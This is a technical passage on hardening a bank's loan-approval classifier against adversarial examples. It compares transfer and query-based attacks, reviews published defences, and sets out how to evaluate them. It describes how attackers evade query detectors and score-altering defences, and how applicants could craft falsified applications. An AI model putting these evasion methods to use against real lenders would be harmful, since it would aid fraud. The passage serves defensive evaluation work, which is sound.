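Training on multi-step attacks can cause a similar problem. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on three kinds of multi-step gradient-based attack on handwritten digits. The networks learned to ignore pixel changes below a threshold, so their loss rose in a step that didn't show up in the gradients. They appeared robust, but gradient-free attacks reduced their accuracy to about 50%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks as a possible remedy, though it takes a lot of computation. This is a reason to keep query-based examples in the training data even when the model is a neural network.

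Query-based training could have its own degenerate solution, in which the model learns to steer a search with a limited number of queries in the wrong direction without removing the weak points. This can happen only if the bank generates new examples during training. In adversarial retraining, the examples come from the finished old model, which the new model can't influence. They are therefore already transfer examples for the new model, though all from one source.

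### PubDef: training only on transfer examples

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, designed a defence against an attacker who can download any public model for the same task but can't train a model or send many queries. For other attackers, they rely on measures such as keeping the model's parameters secret, limiting queries and watching for suspicious patterns.

The problem can be treated as a game in which the attacker picks from a finite list of pairs, each with one public model and one attack method, and the defender picks a model. Sitawarin and colleagues first gave the defender four models, each trained against examples from a different source. If both sides choose at random with the best odds, the defender's expected accuracy is 73.0%. They then trained one model on an equal mix of all four sources, and its accuracy against each source was between 90.4% and 96.3%.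 There is no known efficient way to find the best mix, so the researchers rely on rules of thumb.

Their main rule is to take one source from each of four groups of public models, sorted by how they were trained: normally, against one of two kinds of adversarial example, or against common image damage such as blur. They replace a source if another model from the same group is more dangerous. On small colour photographs, four sources chosen this way gave 88.6% accuracy under the strongest attack. Four sources drawn at random gave 62.9% on average, less than the best adversarially trained network's 68.8%. Leaving out the group trained against image damage lowered accuracy to 56.9%, while using all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one point.

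The test paired 24 public models with 11 attack methods, and nearly all of the 264 combinations were absent from training. On ImageNet, PubDef had 62.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 36.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 63.0% for the adversarially trained network and 80.4% for an undefended one.

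Sitawarin and colleagues also compared several ways of combining the losses. The table gives accuracy under the strongest transfer attack.

| Loss on the transfer examples | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random source at each step | 88.6% | 50.8% | 58.6% |
| Average over all sources | 86.8% | 50.3% | 62.3% |
| Worst source only | 87.0% | 50.9% | 57.3% |
| Average, with more weight on sources that cause higher loss | 88.4% | 51.1% | 63.0% |

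The last method, a compromise between averaging and the worst case, was best or nearly best on all three datasets. It is a sensible starting point for a bank that doesn't know which attack will be stronger.

PubDef gives little protection against other attackers. An attacker with full access to the network can reduce its accuracy to 0%. Square Attack with 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, while the best adversarially trained network kept 67.3%. On CIFAR-100, PubDef kept 0.3%, less than the undefended network's 1.8%. Adding random noise to every input raised PubDef's accuracy under Square Attack on CIFAR-10 to 79.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.1% to 88.9%. Random noise would also be hard for a bank to use on loan applications, because two identical applications might get different decisions.

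The method also relies on the defender knowing the attacker's likely surrogates. Someone attacking a bank would normally have to train a surrogate, which PubDef assumes the attacker can't do.

### Data-centric robust learning

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) generates all the transfer examples before training starts. It adds 100,000 of them to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and each epoch uses the 50,000 images the network is least confident about. In the paper's comparison, ordinary adversarial training generated about 5 million images.

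Under an attack built on several surrogates, a network trained this way was 87.1% accurate, compared with 82.7% after ordinary adversarial training and 10.2% with no defence. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 83.8%, so the attack had made the images easier for it to classify. One likely reason is that the attack uses each image's correct label to calculate the change. Different classes therefore get different kinds of change, and a network can learn to identify the class from the change. If a bank's model does better on falsified applications than on genuine ones, the bank should suspect that the model has learned to recognise the attack's changes.

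The surrogates in that test were trained normally. An attacker who knew the enlarged training set cut accuracy to 53.1%, and one who also knew the training loss cut it to 34.7%. This fits the finding that hardened surrogates are much better at fooling hardened targets.

The protection barely extended to query-based attacks either. Square Attack with 2,500 queries reduced the network's accuracy to 1.9%. Adding a separate defence that alters the scores the model returns raised this to 78.6%, compared with 71.8% for that defence alone. Altering the scores would probably not stop HopSkipJump, which needs only labels.

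### Training settings that help against one attack and hurt against the other

A defender can also change a network's robustness without any adversarial examples. Zimmer and Karame varied four ordinary training settings and measured accuracy under a transfer attack built on ten surrogates and under Square Attack with 500 queries.

| Setting | Better against transfer attacks | Better against query-based attacks |
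|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each parameter update) | Lower | Higher |
| Weight decay (pull of the parameters towards zero) | Lower | Higher |
| Batch size (rows per update) | Larger | Smaller |
| Momentum (influence of earlier updates) | Lower | Lower, with little effect |

Their explanation is based on how smooth the network's loss surface is. A low learning rate tends to produce a bumpier surface, whose gradients point in different directions from those of a typical surrogate, so transferred examples miss. But a bumpy surface also brings misclassified inputs closer. The smallest change $\delta$ that fools the network satisfies approximately

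$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $c$ is how much the loss must rise before the network makes a mistake, and $\sigma$ measures how sharply the surface curves. With $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 2$, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the guaranteed distance from 0.375 to 0.25. A query-based attack then has less far to go.

The largest gain against transfer attacks was 64 percentage points, and the largest against queries was 28. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

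| Model | Unaltered | Transfer attack | Query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network, learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Three networks on separate data, learning rate 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Three networks on separate data, learning rate 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| Five networks on separate data, joint settings | 87% | 62% | 44% |
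| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Zimmer and Karame found the joint settings by searching 100 combinations for the best balance between robustness to the two attacks and ordinary accuracy. The settings worked, but adversarial training protected better against both attacks, especially the query-based one, though it took up to 40 hours per model on a graphics processor. On ImageNet, a low learning rate helped much less. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 69% to 47%.

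All ten surrogates used ordinary settings, so an attacker who trained surrogates at a low learning rate might do better. A bank with a neural network can include these settings in its usual tuning, but random forests have no equivalent of the learning rate.

### Steps for a bank

The image results suggest a procedure for tabular data:

1. Divide the genuine applications between the target and the surrogates before duplicating any rows.
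2. Train several surrogates that differ in design and training. Include neural networks with usable gradients, at least one hardened surrogate, and one trained on a small sample, as an outsider's might be.
3. Set aside at least one ordinary and one hardened surrogate. Build no training examples on them, so that they can later stand in for an unknown attacker.
4. Run a transfer attack on each remaining surrogate, starting from the target's training rows. Use an attack that penalises incoherent changes, apply the feature constraints, and discard rows that an anomaly detector flags.
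5. Keep transfer examples that fool their surrogate even if they don't fool the current target. The next version of the target may have different weak points.
6. Run the query-based attack on the target, starting from the same rows.
7. Train on the original, query-based and transfer versions together. If each rejected application has three versions, give each version a weight of one third, so that rejections don't gain influence overall.
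8. Attack the new model with queries again and repeat step 7. The transfer examples can stay the same, because the surrogates haven't changed.
9. Train two more models on the same number of altered rows, one with only query-based examples and one with only transfer examples. Compare all three on the surrogates from step 3.

For a tree ensemble, the worst-case variant means finding the altered version of each application that the current model gets most wrong, keeping only that version, and rebuilding the trees.

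Image studies have tried using several sources, choosing different kinds of source, and testing on models kept out of training. On tabular data, Simonetto et al., Dyrmishi et al., and Melo et al. hardened models, but none trained a model on query-based and transfer examples together.

The weights in step 7 and the coherence filter in step 4 are therefore guesses that the bank has to check on its own data. The choice of surrogates in step 2 is the least certain part. PubDef's groups come from the ways people train image networks, and loan models may differ more in the features they use or the customers in their training data. If the bank's surrogates all come from its own records, they may resemble each other more than they resemble an attacker's, and the surrogates from step 3 would then make the model look safer than it is.

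## What an evaluation of the defence should include

A bank that has hardened its model still needs to know how often each kind of attack succeeds. The evaluation can follow this order:

1. Write down what the attacker can see, what data they have and whether they know the feature constraints.
2. Run query-based attacks on the hardened model, with increasing numbers of queries.
3. Run transfer attacks from several surrogates. Some should be hardened, and some should have played no part in training.
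4. If the model has usable gradients, add a gradient-based attack with full access.
5. Reject altered rows that break a constraint.
6. Measure the coherence of the remaining rows.
7. Report accuracy on unaltered rows, separately for each class.
8. Count the rows that at least one attack beat, and give the margin of error.

### Describing the attacker

In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto and colleagues defined ten scenarios for tabular models by combining five levels of access and data with two levels of knowledge about the constraints.

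| Access to the model | Data | Knows the constraints | Doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full training set | A1 | A2 |
| Queries only | Full training set | B1 | B2 |
| None | Full training set | C1 | C2 |
| None | Part of the training set, such as 10% | D1 | D2 |
| None | Other rows from the same source | E1 | E2 |

A dishonest loan applicant is closest to the last row. The bank should assume that this applicant knows the constraints, since anyone can look up how an instalment depends on the loan amount. Transfer attacks that ignored the constraints failed even against undefended models, so a bank that tested only E2 would see every attack fail, whether or not it had hardened its model.

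The paper describes the attacker in scenario B as seeing only the model's yes-or-no decision, but it tests this scenario with MoEvA2, which needs the model's probability. A bank should test attacks that use only the decision separately from attacks that use the probability, because applicants normally see only the decision.

Scenario E also assumes that the attacker's data come from the same source as the target's. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found little research on attackers with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's. It describes this as perhaps the most relevant case in practice. For a bank, this could mean an attacker with another lender's records. Attacks tend to succeed less often when the data differ more, so scenario E is a cautious choice.

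*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used checklist, recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Here, the attacker would know that the bank trained on query-based examples, and could train a surrogate the same way.

### Repeating the query-based attacks

The bank has to run new attacks against the hardened model, and these should include attacks it didn't train on. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to its training attack, even if that was the strongest attack available beforehand. They add that running several nearly identical attacks is of little use. A bank that trained on the boundary attack or HopSkipJump should therefore also test with a quite different attack, such as MoEvA2.

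To check that a search has run for long enough, the bank can double the number of queries and see whether more rows fall. On tables, the result can be surprising. These are the robust accuracies of two undefended loan networks under MoEvA2 in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*:

| Queries per application | RLN | VIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 26.9% |
| 20,000 | 4.2–5.3% | 30.8–31.5% |
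| 40,000 | 7.6% | 33.2% |

The attack became less successful beyond 10,000 queries. A real attacker with 40,000 queries could avoid this by stopping at 10,000. To keep a longer search from making the model look safer, the bank should save every successful row from every run and count an application as beaten if any run beat it.

### Choosing surrogates and running transfer attacks

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that withstanding one transfer attack may not imply general robustness, because the attack's success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the target. A common mistake is to build the adversarial examples only on the original, undefended model.

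The bank of surrogates should include at least one that resembles the hardened model as closely as possible, with the same design and the same query-based training but different data. It should also include the surrogates that were kept out of training and some that are hardened in other ways, since image attacks on hardened targets worked much better when they were built on hardened surrogates.

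Suya and colleagues identify several errors in how researchers run transfer attacks. One is stopping as soon as the example fools the surrogate. In their image tests, attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising long afterwards. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. The tabular transfer attack that Itzhakev and colleagues used also stops once the example fools the surrogate, so its success rates may understate what an attacker could achieve by running it for longer.

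There is no reliable rule for when to stop. Against a hardened image network, the attack's success rate peaked after about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogate kept changing until the end. A bank can, for example, save the altered row after 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps and test all four versions. To measure the success rate of an attacker who gets only one try, the bank should first choose the number of steps using separate applications.

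Another error is to give every attack the same number of steps. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks, one nearly twice as fast per step as the other. The faster one did slightly worse when both ran for the same number of steps, but better when both ran for the same time. An attacker preparing a loan application at home has little reason to count steps, so a time limit is more realistic.

Researchers also compare new attacks with baselines that have less information. One published attack used four surrogates to guide its queries, and its inventors compared it with Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could, by running a transfer attack first and then using Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack had failed.

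| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| Published attack with surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

Combining a transfer attack with a query-based attack took about a twentieth of the queries that Square Attack needed alone. None of the ten tabular scenarios covers an attacker who uses both methods, so the bank should add this test. An applicant who can't send 2,317 applications might be able to send a few after preparing a promising attack on a surrogate model.

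Easy tests can hide differences between attacks. Almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time against undefended image networks when the budget is large, but the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points against a hardened network. A bank that chooses its test attacks by how well they do against the old model could therefore choose a weak attack.

### Errors in reporting transfer results

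Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and found that some did not outperform established baselines under the same settings. They recommend comparing attacks within one category, such as those that use several surrogates, and reporting how much computation each needs.

They also found that many researchers test adversarial images without first saving them as ordinary image files. Saving rounds the pixel values, which can undo the attack. A bank should likewise save each altered row in the format in which applications arrive, then read it back before sending it to the model. The model should be the current version, with all its usual data processing. Standard image networks have become more robust with recent updates, so results for older versions can be out of date.

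The benchmark's figures show why accuracy on unaltered inputs matters. I-FGSM, a basic transfer attack, has a success rate of 17.7% against Inception-v3, an undefended network, and 39.7% against an adversarially trained one. The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, and the adversarially trained network would probably have misclassified many of the images without the attack, so the higher rate probably doesn't mean that adversarial training made the network easier to attack. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* avoids this problem by attacking only rows that the model classifies correctly.

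### Estimating the risk from unknown surrogates

However many surrogates a bank tries, an attacker may use a different one. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible and propose testing a deliberately varied selection:

1. Measure how similar each candidate surrogate is to the target. They use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks' layers respond to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1.
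2. Choose at least one surrogate with a high score, such as 0.55 or more, and at least one with a low score, such as 0.35 or less.
3. Use at least three surrogates in total, and preferably five or more.
4. Run attacks from all of them, and use regression to estimate the risk.

Testing both similar and dissimilar surrogates is sensible, but the proposal comes without an experiment. The suggested thresholds are based on the 20 image networks that Klause and Bunzel compared. The average score was 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so both thresholds are two standard deviations from the average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only about one pair in 40 would reach each threshold. A target with 19 candidate surrogates would often have none that counted as similar.

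The regression is also doubtful. Klause and Bunzel found no consistent link between similarity and transfer success, and their predictions varied between subsets of the data. With five surrogates, the bank would be fitting a line through only five points, and it would learn more from the individual results. If the success rates are 3%, 4%, 6%, 9% and 15%, the bank should report all five and find out what is different about the surrogate with the 15% rate.

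CKA needs a neural network's internal layers, so a bank that uses a tree ensemble would instead have to compare the changes that fool each model.

### Gradients and sanity checks

A gradient-based attack with full access to the model shows what an attacker could do if the model leaked. Its success rate can also be compared with those of query-based and transfer attacks. Carlini and colleagues expect it to succeed more often because it uses more information. If it doesn't, the model's gradients may be misleading.

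On tabular data, query-based attacks may also work better than gradient-based ones because many gradient-based attacks have trouble with feature constraints. The bank can tell the two explanations apart by running the same attacks on the undefended model. If query-based attacks already worked much better there, the constraints are probably the cause. If the difference appeared only after adversarial training, the training may have made the gradients less useful without removing the model's weak points.

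Some other checks need little work:

- A larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate.
- With a very large budget, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or below.
- Random changes of the same size should succeed less often than a real attack.
- The attack should work on the undefended model. If it fails there too, its failure on the hardened model is no evidence of protection.

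The second check needs care when an attacker can't change every feature or must obey constraints, because some applications may be impossible to turn into approvals. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist.

A mathematical proof that no valid change within the budget fools the model is stronger than any of these tests, and it covers transfer attacks too. But each proof covers only one applicant's application, and for many models the calculations take too long.

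### Invalid and incoherent rows

An altered row that breaks a constraint counts as a failed attack, but the bank should record why it failed. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, MoEvA2's rows for one loan network satisfied one equation between features only 31.7% of the time and another only 8.2%. The gradient-based attacks, which recalculate the features in such equations, always satisfied both. MoEvA2 still succeeded on most applications, so these figures probably include many unfinished candidates. But an attack that wastes queries on rows that break the equations can make a model look stronger than it is. The bank could recalculate those features during the search and check whether the attack succeeds on more applications.

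The bank should report the success rate for valid rows twice, once with all of them and once without those that an anomaly detector flags. It should measure the rows that beat the hardened model, because hardening may have removed mainly the incoherent rows. The number of changed features is also worth reporting.

If the bank plans to reject flagged applications, it also has to report how many honest ones it would reject. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the trade-off between catching attacks and rejecting honest applications for a range of thresholds.

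### How a defence can pass the query tests and still fail

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, designed a defence that alters the scores a model returns but not the model itself. Attacks such as Square Attack work by lowering the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, and the defence makes this margin appear to rise when it is falling.

The defence divides the possible margins into intervals of width $\tau$ and reverses the order within each one. If $l$ is the true margin of the predicted class, the basic version aims to report

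$$l' = m-(l-m), \qquad m=\left(\left\lfloor \frac{l}{\tau}\right\rfloor+\frac12\right)\tau$$

where $m$ is the middle of the interval and $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. With $\tau=6$, the first interval runs from 0 to 6 and its middle is 3. Suppose an attacker starts with a true margin of 5, which the defence reports as 1. A good change lowers the true margin to 4, but the reported margin rises to 2. The attacker thinks that the change made things worse and discards it.

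The reported margin never crosses zero, so the predicted label stays the same. The defence also keeps the confidence scores close to realistic values, so ordinary users hardly notice. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested it on small colour photographs against Square Attack with 2,500 queries:

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 0.09% |
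| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 67.44% |
| Altered scores | 94.84% | 80.59% |

Altering the scores does better than adversarial training on all of these figures, but it doesn't protect against transfer attacks, which don't use the target's scores. An example built on a surrogate that would fool the undefended network will also fool the defended one, because both give it the same label. A transfer attack that succeeds on 60% of images without the defence would still succeed on about 60% with it. Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't stop transfer attacks or attacks that use only labels, since it hardly moves the decision boundary.

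Attackers who use scores can also adapt to the defence. Setting Square Attack to follow rising margins instead of falling ones lowered accuracy after 100 queries from 81.36% to 57.31%. A smoother version of the defence kept accuracy at 76.41%. QueryNet, an attack that trains surrogate models on the target's answers, reduced the basic version's accuracy to 49.63% after 2,500 queries.

Adversarial training could have a similar effect if it leads to a degenerate solution. A bank can check for this by comparing attacks that use the model's scores with attacks that use only its labels. If the score-based attacks fail but a label-only or transfer attack succeeds, the model's weak points are probably still there.

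### Detecting suspicious sequences of queries

Another type of defence stores past queries and flags new ones that resemble them, since a query-based attack sends many slightly different versions of the same input. AdvQDet, one such detector for images, usually flags an attack by the third query.

A transfer attacker may send only one input, which leaves a stateful detector no sequence of queries to detect. Ali, Azad and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that stateful detectors weren't designed for transfer attacks and that nobody has systematically tested them against such attacks. In their results, the standard Square Attack beat AdvQDet on 4.5% of images, each time with its first query. The detector had no earlier query to compare it with, which suggests that it would also miss a single transferred example.

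Even against repeated queries, detectors can be weaker than they first appear. Ali and colleagues tested three whose designers had reported that an advanced attack never succeeded:

- Square Attack beat GWAD on 63.7% of images with changes mostly too small to notice.
- A version of Square Attack that changes 150 squares at a time beat QPA on 67.5% of images after four restarts.
- A new attack called DazzlePatch beat AdvQDet on 39.0% of images after nine restarts.

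For each query, DazzlePatch places the centre of the attacked image inside the border of a different photograph, so the queries look less alike. The attacker restores the original border at the end. Restarts matter because an attacker can open another account or wait until the detector deletes old queries, which it can't store forever.

Detectors can also flag honest users. On a dataset of German traffic signs, AdvQDet wrongly flagged 99.5% of the images of one speed-limit sign at its looser setting and 72.6% at its stricter one, because signs from different classes look similar. Loan applications can also look alike, especially when a bank offers only a few standard products. An honest applicant who corrects a typo and reapplies would submit the kind of near-copy that the detector is designed to flag.

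The bank should therefore test the hardened model without a detector or altered scores, then test the complete system. If query-based attacks succeed on 20% of applications against the model alone and 2% against the complete system, most of the protection comes from the detector and altered scores. The bank shouldn't expect the same improvement against transferred examples.

### Combining the results

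Separate success rates for query-based and transfer attacks don't show how many applications are vulnerable to at least one of them. Suppose a bank tests 1,000 applications that its hardened model classifies correctly. Query-based attacks succeed on 80 and transfer attacks on 150. Both succeed on 50 of the same applications, so 180 are vulnerable in total.

| | Transfer attack succeeds | Transfer attack fails | Total |
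|---|---|---|---|
| Query-based attack succeeds | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Query-based attack fails | 100 | 820 | 920 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

In total, $80+150-50=180$ applications fall to at least one attack, so robust accuracy is 82%. The bank would have reported 92% if it had tested only with queries, and 88.5% if it had averaged the two results. Carlini and colleagues recommend calculating the worst case for each input in this way:

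$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(a(x_i))=y_i\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of applications, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks, and $a(x_i)$ is application $x_i$ after attack $a$. The term in brackets is 1 if the model still gives the correct label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise, so the minimum is 0 if any attack succeeds.

The table also shows how often the query-based tests missed a vulnerability to transfer attacks. Of the 150 applications that transfer attacks beat, 100 had passed every query-based test. If the two kinds of attack had found the same weak points, almost none of the 150 would have passed.

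The worst case can exaggerate the risk from a transfer attacker who gets only one try. Suppose the bank tests its model with attacks built on five surrogates, and each surrogate's attacks fool the model on a different 3% of applications. Together they fool it on 15%, but an attacker who can't tell which surrogate will work on a given application succeeds only 3% of the time. The bank should report both figures. It should also use the same attacks for every model it compares, because adding an attack can lower the worst-case accuracy but never raise it.

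### Sampling error

A small test can make two models look different when they aren't. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ rows, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Itzhakev and colleagues attacked 182 Twitter users. With a success rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/182}\approx0.032$, or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 2% and 8%. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,825 users, ten times as many.

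If an attack never succeeds, the formula gives a misleading margin of zero. A common rule of thumb is to use $3/n$ as the upper limit on the true success rate, so after no successes on 182 rows, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

Repeating the attack on the same rows doesn't reduce this error. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* reports averages over five runs with different random starts, and the results often vary by less than 1 point. This variation comes from the attack, and doesn't show how much the result would change with other applications or a retrained model. To find out, a bank has to draw more test rows and train each model several times.

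### An experiment that would answer the main question

To find out whether query-based training protects against transfer attacks, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the kind of adversarial example they learn from. The Lending Club data would be suitable, because the version in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* has 915,000 loans for training and 305,000 for testing, and about a fifth of the borrowers defaulted. The researchers would choose 10,000 training loans from these borrowers and train four versions of the same model:

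| Version | Rows added to the training data |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 10,000 unaltered copies |
| Query-based | 10,000 query-based examples |
| Transfer | 10,000 transfer examples |
| Mixed | 5,000 of each kind |

All four versions would start from the same loans, and all altered rows would have to meet the same constraints and perturbation budget. The unaltered copies in the first version keep its class balance the same as in the others.

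The training examples could come from HopSkipJump and the transfer attack that Itzhakev and colleagues used, but the tests would need different attacks. One good choice is to run MoEvA2 directly on each model, then run it on new surrogates and send each result to the model once. Both tests would use the same search method, so any difference would come from whether the attacker had searched on the target or on a surrogate. The researchers should also add a gradient-based transfer attack and harden some of the new surrogates.

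The main result would be how much of the possible protection query-based training provides:

$$\text{carry-over}=\frac{s_{\text{none}}-s_{\text{query}}}{s_{\text{none}}-s_{\text{transfer}}}$$

Each $s$ is the success rate of the new transfer attacks against one version of the model. Suppose they succeed on 30% of loans with no hardening, 24% after query-based training and 12% after transfer training. The carry-over is $6/18$, or one third. A value near 1 means query-based examples protect about as well as transfer examples, and a value near 0 means they hardly help. If transfer training doesn't help, the ratio is meaningless and the researchers should report only the success rates.

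Evaluators could then repeat the calculation using only test examples that an anomaly detector doesn't flag. If the carry-over is much lower for these examples, that would support Itzhakev and colleagues' warning that training on less coherent examples leaves gaps. If it stays the same, coherence probably matters less than they suspected.

The experiment should cover at least one tree ensemble and one neural network, with five training runs for each version and about 2,000 test loans. A second dataset would show whether the result is specific to loans. Generating the query-based examples would take the most time, about 60 days on one desktop computer at the speed Itzhakev and colleagues measured, or less than four days on 16. The researchers could also compare versions trained with equal computing time, to help a bank with a limited budget choose which kind to train.
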